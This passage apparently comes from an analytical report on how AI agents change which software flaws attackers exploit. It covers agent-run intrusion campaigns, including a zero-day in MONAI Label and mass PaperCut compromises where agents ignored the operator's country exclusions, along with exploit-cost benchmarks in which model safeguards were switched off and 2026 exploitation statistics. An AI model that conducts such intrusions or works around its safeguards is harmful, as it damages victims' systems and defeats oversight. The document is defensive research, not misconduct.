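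The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, yet GreyNoise's country figures include 20 victims in eight of those countries. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't follow the list. Sixteen of the 20 victims were in Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Blackpoint found a later instruction in the project files to keep those four countries out of new target lists, which suggests that someone noticed the mistake.

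The victims mostly reflect PaperCut's customer base, which GreyNoise says is why education accounts for 204 of the 440 systems. The attacker gained full control of the internal network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise found that long gaps between the first break-in and full control were due to the attacker not following up. With hundreds of machines already compromised, the attacker was slowed mainly by deciding which victims to pursue.

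### MONAI Label: starting from the target

In a campaign against East Asian universities, AI agents started from a list of targets rather than a flaw. On 10 September 2026, Amazon's security researchers found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents, and anyone could read its history. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator had supplied internet addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine, and the agents planned the rest.

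Most of the attempts failed. One took 148 actions over 16 hours and included an attempt to exploit Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. In another, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations. They succeeded against a machine running an open-source medical imaging application, where they found a previously unreported flaw that could be exploited without logging in. Amazon did not name the application, but its maintainers' advisory identifies it as MONAI Label, according to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 013*.

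The agents first used the flaw to write files on the server about 11 minutes after they first surveyed the application. Reed points out that some coverage reported full control in 11 minutes, when full control came only in a later session. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or public mention.

The operator chose the victims, and the software on their machines determined which flaws the agents could look for. MONAI Label would have been a bad candidate by the n8n agent's criteria, because medical imaging research is a small field and the flaw had no public exploit, severity score or CVE. The agents arrived at it because the machine was on the list and other ways in had failed elsewhere. CISA added the flaw to its known-exploited list on 23 November, about eleven weeks after the campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers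 Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

The addresses on the list all belonged to universities in East Asia outside mainland China, but neither Greig nor The Hacker News reports how the operator compiled the list. After the discovery, the operator gave the agents a route into the network of a second university that ran the same vulnerable software, and they used the flaw again there. The operator may have chosen the second university because of the flaw, or may have had it in mind from the start.

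This case also shows that an agent can be poor at judging when to stop. A human attacker would probably have moved on before spending sixteen hours on failed attempts against one machine. For an agent, continuing mainly uses computing time and risks discovery. A system that doesn't weigh the value of its time may find things that an impatient person would miss, but it will also waste most of its effort, as these agents did.

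### Other cases from late 2026

Newer reports mostly describe the same target-first pattern. Greig notes that Google's researchers saw attackers use Cairn against US aerospace companies and found it good at getting from a target's address to the operator's goal. The security firm Gambit Security documented a criminal group that used Cairn against online retailers. Attackers have used Artex, a similar framework, against banks and other financial firms in South Korea and Japan, and Microsoft linked Artex to Chinese state-backed hackers who attacked the IT management company ConnectWise. The published accounts identify the companies or industries chosen in these cases, but they include no log of agents weighing one flaw against another, as the DeepSeek agent did.

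The framework may affect which flaws and targets an agent picks. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security told Greig that Cairn is less predictable than tools built for hacking because it imposes less structure on how the agents solve a problem. If so, the model and the operator's prompt mainly determine the selection criteria, which could change whenever the attacker switches to a newer model.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Unit 42, Blackpoint and Amazon each learned how the agents worked because a person or an agent had left a server open to the internet. Careful operators don't leave such records, and they may also choose differently, for example by preferring little-known flaws to famous ones. One new source of evidence depends less on open servers. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy machines captured requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' working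 memory, according to CJ Moses, who heads security for Amazon's integrated security group. Such records could show which flaws agents considered and rejected, information that lists of exploited flaws leave out.

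## How cheaper selection and exploit writing could shift the distribution

The agents in these cases were choosing flaws at a time when flaws were becoming easier to exploit. For two decades, exploiting a flaw had mainly required expert time. RAND, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-days in 2017 and found that a professional needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes each exploit as bespoke because it has to fit one program's memory layout and defences. Disclosed flaws were slow to exploit too. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more.

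### What a working exploit costs

In the best-known early result for AI, from 2024, researchers gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 recently disclosed flaws, and it exploited 13 of them (87 percent), as *FORGE* (2026) recounts. GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

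Larger collections of flaws gave lower success rates. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13 percent. CVE-Genie, the system presented in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), reproduced 51 percent of 841 CVEs at $2.77 each. About 360 of its roughly 410 failures came from trouble setting up the software, time and cost limits, or crashes. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the best three of 20 agents on 80 flaws. These agents worked on simple code libraries but consistently failed on services that had several components and a login.

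By 2026, triggering a known flaw had become very cheap. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced 47 disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at one model setting and 56 at a higher one, usually within an hour. The work cost $4 to $5 a case, including failures.

Taking over a machine is much harder than triggering a flaw on it. *FORGE* triggered about 68 percent of 603 CVEs at $1.50 each, but only 33 of those flaws led to full compromise. Xiao's team at Anthropic found a similar gap on 21 Windows kernel flaws. Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, used 18 of them to crash the system, for about $2,200, or $122 each. It used eight to go from an ordinary account to full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The model had the program from before and after the patch and Microsoft's short advisory, but no source code.

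No other model in that test gained full control of Windows. Much of the fall in cost comes from such increases in the success rate, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on Firefox flaws, the company's Opus 4.6 model produced an exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

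Three later results came from other groups:

- OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one run that exploited and patched 948 Linux flaws for $1.2 million in API cost, the fee for using the model. All 948 let someone with limited access take full control. The system had found them itself, among 1,724 that it identified, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).
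- At Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, it built web pages that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.
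- *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) ran open-weight models on ExploitGym, a benchmark with 869 cases, and counted the exploits that each system produced per $1,000. Failed cases add to the bill, and exploits that hit a different flaw from the intended one don't count.

| Target | What counted as success | API cost per success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel | Full control from an ordinary account | About $2,000 | Xiao and colleagues |
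| Linux kernel | The same, on flaws found in the same run | About $1,280 | Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* |
| Firefox | Reading a visitor's file | About $1,000 | Ament and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, best closed model | Exploit of the intended flaw | About $240 | *DoGNAVY-Exploit* |
| ExploitGym, open-weight models | Exploit of the intended flaw | About $50 and $120 | *DoGNAVY-Exploit* |
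| Stand-in applications | Full compromise | Under $30 | *FORGE* |

The rows measure different things. *FORGE* generated small applications in place of the real products, which probably made the attacks easier. OpenAI's figure includes the cost of finding the flaws and writing patches, so the exploits alone cost less than $1,280 each.

API fees are only part of a real attacker's costs. Epoch's team spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, much of it on building a realistic test environment and on trial runs. That is about $17,000 per release over six releases, but it would be about $3,000 per release over 50, because most of the work needs doing only once. The same method failed against Chrome after about another $100,000. Xiao's team switched off the safeguards that normally stop Anthropic's models from doing such work, though GLM 5.3 never refused.

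*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that production cost limits the supply of exploits but doesn't set their market price by itself, so an API bill doesn't show what an exploit is worth.

AI has also made exploit writing easier for some targets than for others. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan considers exploit writing ideal for automation because a test environment is easy to build and a program can check whether the attack worked. That is true of Firefox and Linux, which anyone can download, but less so of a hospital device or an industrial controller, for which an attacker may have to buy the hardware. CVE-Genie's setup failures suggest that test environments are also hard to build for some ordinary software.

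### A worked example

The effect of lower costs depends on how many flaws are just short of being profitable to exploit. In an invented example, 1,000 disclosed flaws include 10 worth $1,000,000 each to an attacker, 90 worth $50,000 each and 900 worth $2,000 each. These values are the attacker's gains after running costs but before paying for the exploit.

| Cost per exploit | Flaws that pay | Total profit | Flaws used with 20 campaigns | Profit with 20 campaigns |
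|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | $9.0 million | 10 | $9.0 million |
| $10,000 | 100 | $13.5 million | 20 | $10.3 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $15.3 million | 20 | $10.5 million |

Without a limit on campaigns, the number of exploited flaws rises a hundredfold while profit rises by 70 percent. The 900 least valuable flaws bring in only $0.9 million in total. The number of exploited flaws could therefore rise sharply without attackers earning much more.

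Now suppose attackers can run only 20 campaigns, each built on one flaw. They use the 10 best flaws and 10 from the middle group, so the number of exploited flaws only doubles. The last tenfold fall in cost changes nothing, because attackers would need to run more than 100 campaigns before using a $2,000 flaw.

A limit of this kind is realistic, because a campaign also takes time to pick victims, move through their networks and turn access into money. The PaperCut attacker used AI agents throughout but gained full control at only 12 of 395 organisations, mostly for lack of follow-up. If agents also take over the follow-up, the limit might rise from 20 campaigns to 200.

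In this example, the value of selection depends on what an exploit costs. The flaws in the group are worth $16,300 on average. At $100,000 per exploit, an attacker who can't tell the flaws apart shouldn't build any. At $10,000, building exploits for all 1,000 earns a profit of $6.3 million, less than half of what a perfect selector would earn. At $1,000, a selector has no advantage, because every flaw is worth at least the cost of its exploit.

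With only 20 campaigns, however, selection becomes crucial again. At $1,000 per exploit, 20 flaws picked at random would bring in about $306,000 on average, compared with $10.5 million for the best 20. Cheap exploits reduce the value of knowing which flaws can be exploited, but not the value of knowing which are worth a campaign. In the Windows test, knowing in advance which eight of the 21 attempts would succeed would have saved less than $10,000, assuming all the attempts cost about the same.

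The arithmetic assumes that an attacker's gain from a flaw is fixed, but AI could change that too. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) argues that a model could read each victim's files and tailor the extortion, work that used to need too many people. In a test on a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, language models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. A flaw worth $2,000 to a criminal who treats all victims alike might be worth more to one who tailors the extortion to each victim.

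### Five outcomes and their signs

Cheaper selection and exploit writing could lead to at least five outcomes, depending on which limits loosen. These outcomes can happen together, and each would look different in the data.

**Exploited flaws could increase in proportion to disclosures**, but only if attackers' capacity grows along with the supply of flaws. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects something similar. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he predicts mass exploitation campaigns and more activity from groups that used to save their zero-days for rare occasions.

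If the share of each year's CVEs under attack held steady or rose while the number of CVEs grew, that would suggest attackers' capacity was growing. VulnCheck counted 422 flaws published in 2025 that came under attack, or 0.9 percent of that year's CVEs. If the same share of 100,000 CVEs came under attack as quickly, the count would be about 900. If capacity stayed fixed, the count would remain near 420 and the share would fall to about 0.4 percent. A falling share wouldn't prove that capacity was fixed, though, because many of the extra CVEs may be in software that hardly anyone runs.

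Cheaper exploit writing could lead attackers to exploit more obscure and old flaws. Carlini and colleagues explain that attackers have mostly left rarely used software alone because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If exploits become cheaper to build, the smaller program can become worth attacking. Old flaws can too. About 300,000 CVEs had no evidence of exploitation before 2025, and an attacker can run each new model over the whole backlog.

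Exploitation would spread over more than the 672 products and 518 vendors in VulnCheck's 2025 data. A larger share of first attacks would come more than a year after publication, up from 36 percent in 2025. More of the newly exploited flaws would have had no public exploit code. The spread would probably start with open-source software that an agent can install and test, which fits the attack on MONAI Label.

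Attacks will tend to concentrate on the same few flaws, because many attackers use the same models and similar models will tend to pick similar flaws. DeepSeek models powered both the agent that chose n8n and the agents that attacked PaperCut. Free open-weight models are also not far behind the best. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3 performs at the level closed models reached 6 to 7 months earlier. An attacker who has built a test environment for one product will also want to reuse it rather than build another, which adds to the concentration.

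If this happened, more separate groups would attack each exploited flaw, the number of exploited flaws would stay flat, and the top ten or so would account for a growing share of all activity. Crowding is limited when attackers have to split the money. In the worked example, if 20 attackers had to share the $1,000,000 from one flaw, each would get $50,000 and would do just as well alone with a flaw from the middle group. But an agent that doesn't consider what rivals are doing may attack the crowded flaw anyway, and attackers don't always have to split the money, because several can sometimes rob the same victim.

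There is strong evidence that AI speeds up exploit writing, which could lead attackers to exploit the same flaws sooner. In the Firefox test by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour, while fixes typically took 19 days to go from Mozilla's public code to a release. On Windows, the model would have finished all eight exploits before any device on Microsoft's automatic patching schedule received the update.

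Attackers are also working on using AI to turn security patches into exploits. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google discovered an AI framework built to do this. Sometimes AI can find a flaw without the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw before its patch was public, working from a rough idea of what it was about.

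If faster exploit writing only changed the timing of exploitation, the exploited share of each cohort of flaws would rise earlier but end no higher. But it probably also changes which flaws are worth exploiting, because earlier exploits increase the number of reachable targets most for products whose owners patch quickly. If exploited flaws shifted towards browsers and Windows and away from slowly patched equipment, faster exploit writing would be a likely reason.

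An AI agent that makes each step of an attack somewhat more reliable can turn several unimportant flaws into a useful attack. Reliability matters more in a chain of flaws than in a single attack because every step has to work. Three steps that each work half the time succeed together about 12 percent of the time, but at 90 percent each they succeed 73 percent of the time. All of Epoch's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions were chains, combining a flaw from a published fix with an unpublished one that got past the browser's protections. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes agents that remember what they learn about a system across sessions and connect its weaknesses.

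DeSouza argues that the practical difference between a flaw that allows remote code execution and one that needs local access is "rapidly disappearing". That seems too strong, because an attacker still needs a way onto the machine before they can use any of OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* argues more modestly that defenders will have to reconsider some medium-severity flaws as possible parts of an exploit chain.

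If AI triage changed which flaws attackers exploit, a growing share of exploited flaws would have medium severity scores or require an account, and more incident reports would describe attacks that used several flaws. These changes would appear in investigators' reports and on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities before they appeared in data from the edge sensors that supply most of EPSS's training data.

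### The bottleneck dispute

Security specialists disagree about whether exploit writing ever held attackers back. In *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn’t Change a Thing* (April 2026), Jeremiah Grossman of the security firm Root Evidence argues that it hasn't. He accepts that AI can find flaws and write exploits, but says attackers already have more flaws than they use, and most break-ins still start with phishing, reused passwords, forgotten systems or flaws that are years old. He argues that the constraint "has always been selection" and expects criminals to keep scaling what works.

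Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, take the opposite view. They write for the venture capital firm a16z, and investors have a stake in how large a change AI brings. Their case rests mainly on RAND's 22-day figure and Mandiant's series on the time between disclosure and attack.

RAND's study shows that exploits were slow to write, but not that this limited attackers. If the median of 22 days were also the average, about 85 people working 230 days a year could have written exploits for all 884 flaws that VulnCheck saw newly exploited in 2025. Nobody knows how many people with that skill work for criminals or spy agencies, but 85 is not a large number. RAND's study covered zero-days, for which exploit writers have no patch to work from.

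In Mandiant's series, the average attack already came a day before disclosure in 2024, and Ezra and Zhang concede that this happened before AI agents could have been responsible. The professional groups behind those attacks could evidently already write exploits fast enough.

Flaws with public exploit code offer a better test, and Kenna Security's figures for them give each side some support. Attackers were nearly eight times as likely to exploit these flaws as the others, so a readily available exploit may matter a great deal. But attackers left about 80 percent of these flaws unexploited, which supports Grossman, although some of the code may not have worked.

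Ezra and Zhang discuss two older events that also offer mixed evidence. Metasploit made existing exploits easy to use in 2003 but didn't lead to mass exploitation of everything. They reply that someone still had to write each exploit, choose a target and run the attack, jobs that agents are now starting to do. Their preferred precedent is EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency that leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. The WannaCry outbreak used it some weeks later and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. This is strong evidence that a free exploit can do enormous damage, but because the damage came from a single flaw, it does little to show that free exploits widen the range of flaws attackers use.

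Each side relies on assumptions that current evidence doesn't settle. Grossman's argument depends on the number of campaigns staying roughly the same. He offers two possible reasons why attackers ignore most flaws: they prefer familiar tools, or there are too few attackers to use everything. The second reason only weakly supports his conclusion, because agents could make up for the shortage of attackers, and cheap models could let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. He also estimates that 1 to 2 percent of CVEs are ever exploited, compared with 5.8 percent in EPSS data, but the higher figure would hardly change his argument.

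Ezra and Zhang's argument depends on there being a reserve of flaws that attackers would have used if exploits had been easier to write. It also depends on the rest of an attack getting easier along with exploit writing, as they say is happening. They point to attacks on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer get updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months. Those weaknesses look like the kind a person would once have ignored. Their other example, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, went through one engineer's laptop and needed no new vulnerability, which is close to what Grossman would have predicted.

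Grossman says attackers would change their behaviour if defenders fixed the small number of flaws that matter. Cheap exploits make that change much easier for attackers. Suppose defenders in the worked example patch the 10 most valuable flaws before anyone can use them. At $100,000 per exploit, no other flaw is profitable to exploit, so the attacks stop. At $10,000, attackers with 20 campaigns move to the middle group and still make $800,000, compared with the $10.3 million they would have made without the patches. They exploit 20 flaws that defenders could safely have left for later when exploits cost $100,000.

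## What exploitation data show so far

In 2026, attackers exploited more flaws than in the year before, but disclosures grew faster. Three separate counts show both trends but differ widely on the size of the increase. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers January to June, and the September report from Google Threat Intelligence Group runs to the end of August. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's Talos security team, follows CISA's known-exploited list to the end of September.

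| Count | Periods compared | Exploited flaws | Disclosed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | +10% | +45% |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Monthly average, January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | +67% | about +91% |
| Rosendahl, on CISA's list | Year on year, to the end of September | +37% | +105% |

Google reported that attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. With 141 exploited flaws, that implies about 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month, up from about 4,000 a month in 2025.

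If attackers had kept up with the supply of flaws, the two percentages in each row would match. If they could handle only a fixed number of flaws, the exploited count would not have grown. VulnCheck's figures are closest to what a fixed capacity would produce, and Google's are closest to what keeping up would produce. CISA's list had already grown by 30 percent from 2024 to 2025, so much of its 37 percent growth may continue an older trend.

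### How soon attacks follow publication

VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 43 more than in the previous six months. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* reports 432 for the first half of 2025. The increase from that figure is 15 percent, which is a little harder to attribute to chance.

It is fairer to compare flaws at the same age, because older ones have had more time to be exploited. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, in line with 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published CVEs fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Those ratios imply that published CVEs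 rose from about 23,000 to about 35,000 per half-year. If the 194 figure covers the first half of 2025, the share exploited within 31 days fell from about 0.8 percent to about 0.6 percent.

VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which seems to mean faster attacks. Despite that, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before publication day fell from 28.93 percent to 23.43 percent. The counts behind these figures, grouped by each flaw's age when the first evidence appeared, show how both can be true.

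| Time from publication to first evidence | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 128 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 160 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Flaws attacked by day 31 made up 38 percent of the total in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The median delay fell because a larger share of the later attacks hit flaws less than a year old. Growth in the number of published CVEs would cause this shift even if attackers behaved as before. Suppose every 40,000 CVEs produce 40 exploited flaws in their first year and 20 in their second. With steady publication, a third of each year's newly exploited flaws are more than a year old. If publication doubles, the first-year flaws rise to 80 that year while the older ones stay at 20, so the older share drops to a fifth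 and the typical delay shrinks.

Attacks that began 1 to 31 days after publication, however, nearly doubled, from 40 in an average half-year to 75. Growth in disclosures alone would have raised the number to about 59, and chance could account for part of the rest. Attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits would add to this group, because such attacks start only after the vendor has revealed the flaw. The fall in publication-day attacks mostly reverses a 2025 rise in their share, which VulnCheck had put at 23.6 percent in 2024.

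Other sources report far shorter delays. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Zero Day Clock showed a mean time to exploit of minus 8 hours on 23 July 2026, down from 21.5 days in 2025, and a zero-day share of more than 80 percent. The mean is a poor summary because one flaw attacked 300 days before publication cancels out a hundred flaws attacked three days after it. The 2026 mean also left out attacks that had not happened yet. If delays of 0, 100, 300 and 800 days were equally common, the true mean would be 300 days. Six months after publication, only the attacks with delays of 0 and 100 days would have happened, and the mean would appear to be 50 days.

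The same problem affects forecasts. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) fits a curve to yearly groups of flaws in the European Union's vulnerability database, and the curve's median delay falls to one day in 2026 and one hour in 2030. Part of this fall occurs because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, limits this error by timing attacks only on flaws with at least 104 days of follow-up.

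Incomplete follow-up can't explain the whole gap between Zero Day Clock and VulnCheck. VulnCheck's count includes 347 flaws that attackers exploited within a year of publication, and they had exploited 116 of these, or 33 percent, by publication day. That is still far below Zero Day Clock's 80 percent, so the two sources must also differ in which flaws they include or how they date an attack.

Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter. That average covers 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, so it doesn't describe less severe ones.

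### Google's high-risk flaws

Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose from 10.6 to 17.6. This probably understates the growth, because flaws disclosed in 2025 had an average of six months to be exploited before the count ended, while those disclosed in 2026 had only four.

The mix of flaws changed even more than the number. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75, or from 2.3 a month to 9.4. Google gives this rating when an attack would do notable, direct damage without major obstacles. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Greig that such attacks are also expected to be reliable and usually possible on a wide scale.

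Excluding high-risk flaws, 99 flaws were exploited in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. So the entire increase came from high-risk flaws, whose share of the total rose from 22 percent to 53 percent.

An increase in high-risk disclosures explains some of this. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that they rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, when they were still 3 percent of the total. If that share was the same in all eight months, about 1,800 high-risk flaws were disclosed, and attackers exploited about 4 percent of them, compared with about 0.1 percent of all other flaws.

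Attackers may also have exploited a larger share of the high-risk flaws. If high-risk disclosures in 2025 had run at the level of January 2026, attackers would have exploited fewer than 2 percent of them that year. However, Google's own analysts assign the ratings, and they might rate a flaw higher after seeing attackers use it successfully.

Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves between 2 and 3 n-days a month in 2025 and between 6 and 7 in 2026, so n-days contributed about four of the seven extra flaws a month. The rise in zero-days also depends heavily on August 2026, when there were 22 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). The average over the other seven months was a little over 9.

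The growth in n-days fits Google's suggestion that AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that one framework did this without human involvement. But Google's monthly counts don't include which tools the attackers used.

### Why the two counts seem to disagree

CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) presented VulnCheck's figures as evidence that the threat level had not changed, whereas coverage of Google's report emphasised growing exploitation. Yet the absolute increases are close. VulnCheck's count rose by 9, from about 74 flaws a month in 2025 to about 83, and Google's rose by 7. The increase was 12 percent for VulnCheck and 67 percent for Google because Google's starting count was much smaller. Nobody has published a comparison of the two lists, so it isn't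 clear whether the extra flaws are the same ones.

The two counts also draw on different attacks. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs people use to run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Google's count leans towards serious break-ins. If attacks on business software rose sharply while attacks on website plugins rose only slowly, Google's count would show the rise much more clearly.

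VulnCheck also includes flaws of any age. The number more than a year old fell from an average of 160 per half-year to 148, which offset some of the growth among newer flaws. The number exploited within a year of publication rose 23 percent. Google's data also include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month and zero-days peaked.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, a third commercial count that falls between the other two. It also counts 21,667 disclosures, up only 8 percent on the previous period, so estimates of growth in disclosures vary by source too.

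### Which outcomes the figures fit

The 2026 figures best fit attackers exploiting somewhat more flaws, most of them high-risk and many recently patched. They don't fit exploitation rising in proportion to disclosures, although Google's count comes fairly close. The rise in n-days in both organisations' data is some evidence of faster exploitation, but VulnCheck's total for the first 31 days has barely changed in three years.

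The share of first attacks that targeted flaws more than a year old fell from 36 percent to 30 percent. It would be expected to rise if exploits had become easier to develop and attackers had already turned to older flaws as a result. The evidence on obscure software is mixed. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including some small open-source projects, and content management systems made up a larger share of exploited flaws than in the past. But AI products are new targets for attackers of every kind, and VulnCheck attributes the growth in exploited WordPress flaws since 2024 largely to three security companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning far more CVEs to plugins.

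There is little sign so far that AI agents are making modest flaws useful by chaining them together. Such chaining should have raised the share of medium-risk flaws among those exploited, but Google saw that share fall. In Rapid7's data, 34 of the 43 newly exploited flaws needed neither a login nor any action by the victim, and human attackers have long preferred flaws of this kind. However, Rapid7 included only high and critical flaws, so its sample would have missed most of the modest flaws used in chains.

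The published figures can't show whether attackers are concentrating on the same flaws, because neither VulnCheck nor Google reports how many separate groups exploited each one. In both datasets, about 14 percent of the flaws are in network edge devices, so attackers still favour the same kind of equipment, but this doesn't show whether they favour the same flaws within it.

### Flaws that AI found

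AI could also affect what attackers exploit by changing which flaws become public. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3 percent. That is close to the overall rate of 1.4 percent, and VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4 percent is the number of exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of CVEs published in six months, while the AI-found flaws were mostly new. Judging by the ages in VulnCheck's counts, attackers had exploited between 0.5 percent and about 1 percent of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 by the end of June. AI-found flaws may therefore have been exploited somewhat more often than other new flaws. At a rate of 1 percent, attackers would have exploited about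 11 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, and chance could easily explain the difference between 11 and the actual 14. At 0.5 percent, they would have exploited about 5, and 14 would be surprising.

The AI-found flaws also had little time to attract attacks. CyberScoop points out that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws with AI, began only in April, and similar efforts by Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. VulnCheck counted 126 published CVEs from Glasswing, one of which attackers had exploited. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, but most have no public CVE, so they can't appear on a list of exploited CVEs.

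Google found that 50 percent of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of the others. In the data Jacobs and colleagues used for the first EPSS paper, attackers exploited 7.1 percent of the flaws from 2016 to 2018 that allowed code execution and about 2.3 percent of the rest. At those rates, the larger share of code-execution flaws would raise the exploitation rate of the likely AI discoveries to about a third above that of the others.

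Google also rated the AI-found flaws riskier overall, with 58 percent medium-risk and 39 percent low-risk, compared with 28 percent medium and 69 percent low for the other flaws. That leaves about 3 percent of each group with higher ratings. High-risk flaws account for all the growth in Google's exploitation count, so AI discovery doesn't seem to explain that growth by making a larger share of flaws high-risk. It could still contribute by adding to the total number of flaws.

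Google attributes the difference mainly to researchers often pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure and sensitive access controls. A human team that searched the same software might find equally serious flaws.

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an analysis by the security firm Securin, seems to contradict Google's analysis. It compares the types of mistake in AI-found flaws with those in 2026 flaws that have public exploits, and gives them a low similarity score of 0.22. The AI-found flaws were concentrated in deeper coding errors, such as memory corruption and faulty cryptographic checks. Both results can be true, because Google classified flaws by what an attacker gains and Securin by what the programmer got wrong. A memory error may allow code execution in principle but be hard to exploit in practice. If AI makes such exploits easier to write, the pattern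 Securin found will be a worse guide to what attackers use.

The best-known exploited flaw in this group is CVE-2026-1731, which an AI research agent called Hacktron AI found autonomously in BeyondTrust's remote access software. The flaw let attackers run commands without logging in, and the software gives people privileged access to other machines. Markovic and Greig report from Google's data that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed backdoors and cryptocurrency miners.

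The BeyondTrust case shows how quickly attackers use a useful flaw, whether a person or an AI finds it. Lachlan Davidson found React2Shell, with no AI agent credited, and attacks on it began within hours of its disclosure. None of the accounts of the BeyondTrust attacks describes AI choosing the flaw or writing the exploit, so AI's only known role was finding the flaw. The six groups may also be an example of crowding, but human attackers would crowd onto a flaw this useful without AI.

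### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The records don't reliably label flaws that AI helped find, and they almost never label attacks that used AI. CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery, and Google notes that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE. *SoK* therefore relies on the credits in each record and on lists that companies publish. By that measure, the number of records crediting a system based on a language model grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 14.8. Some of that growth may come from companies becoming more eager to credit their AI systems.

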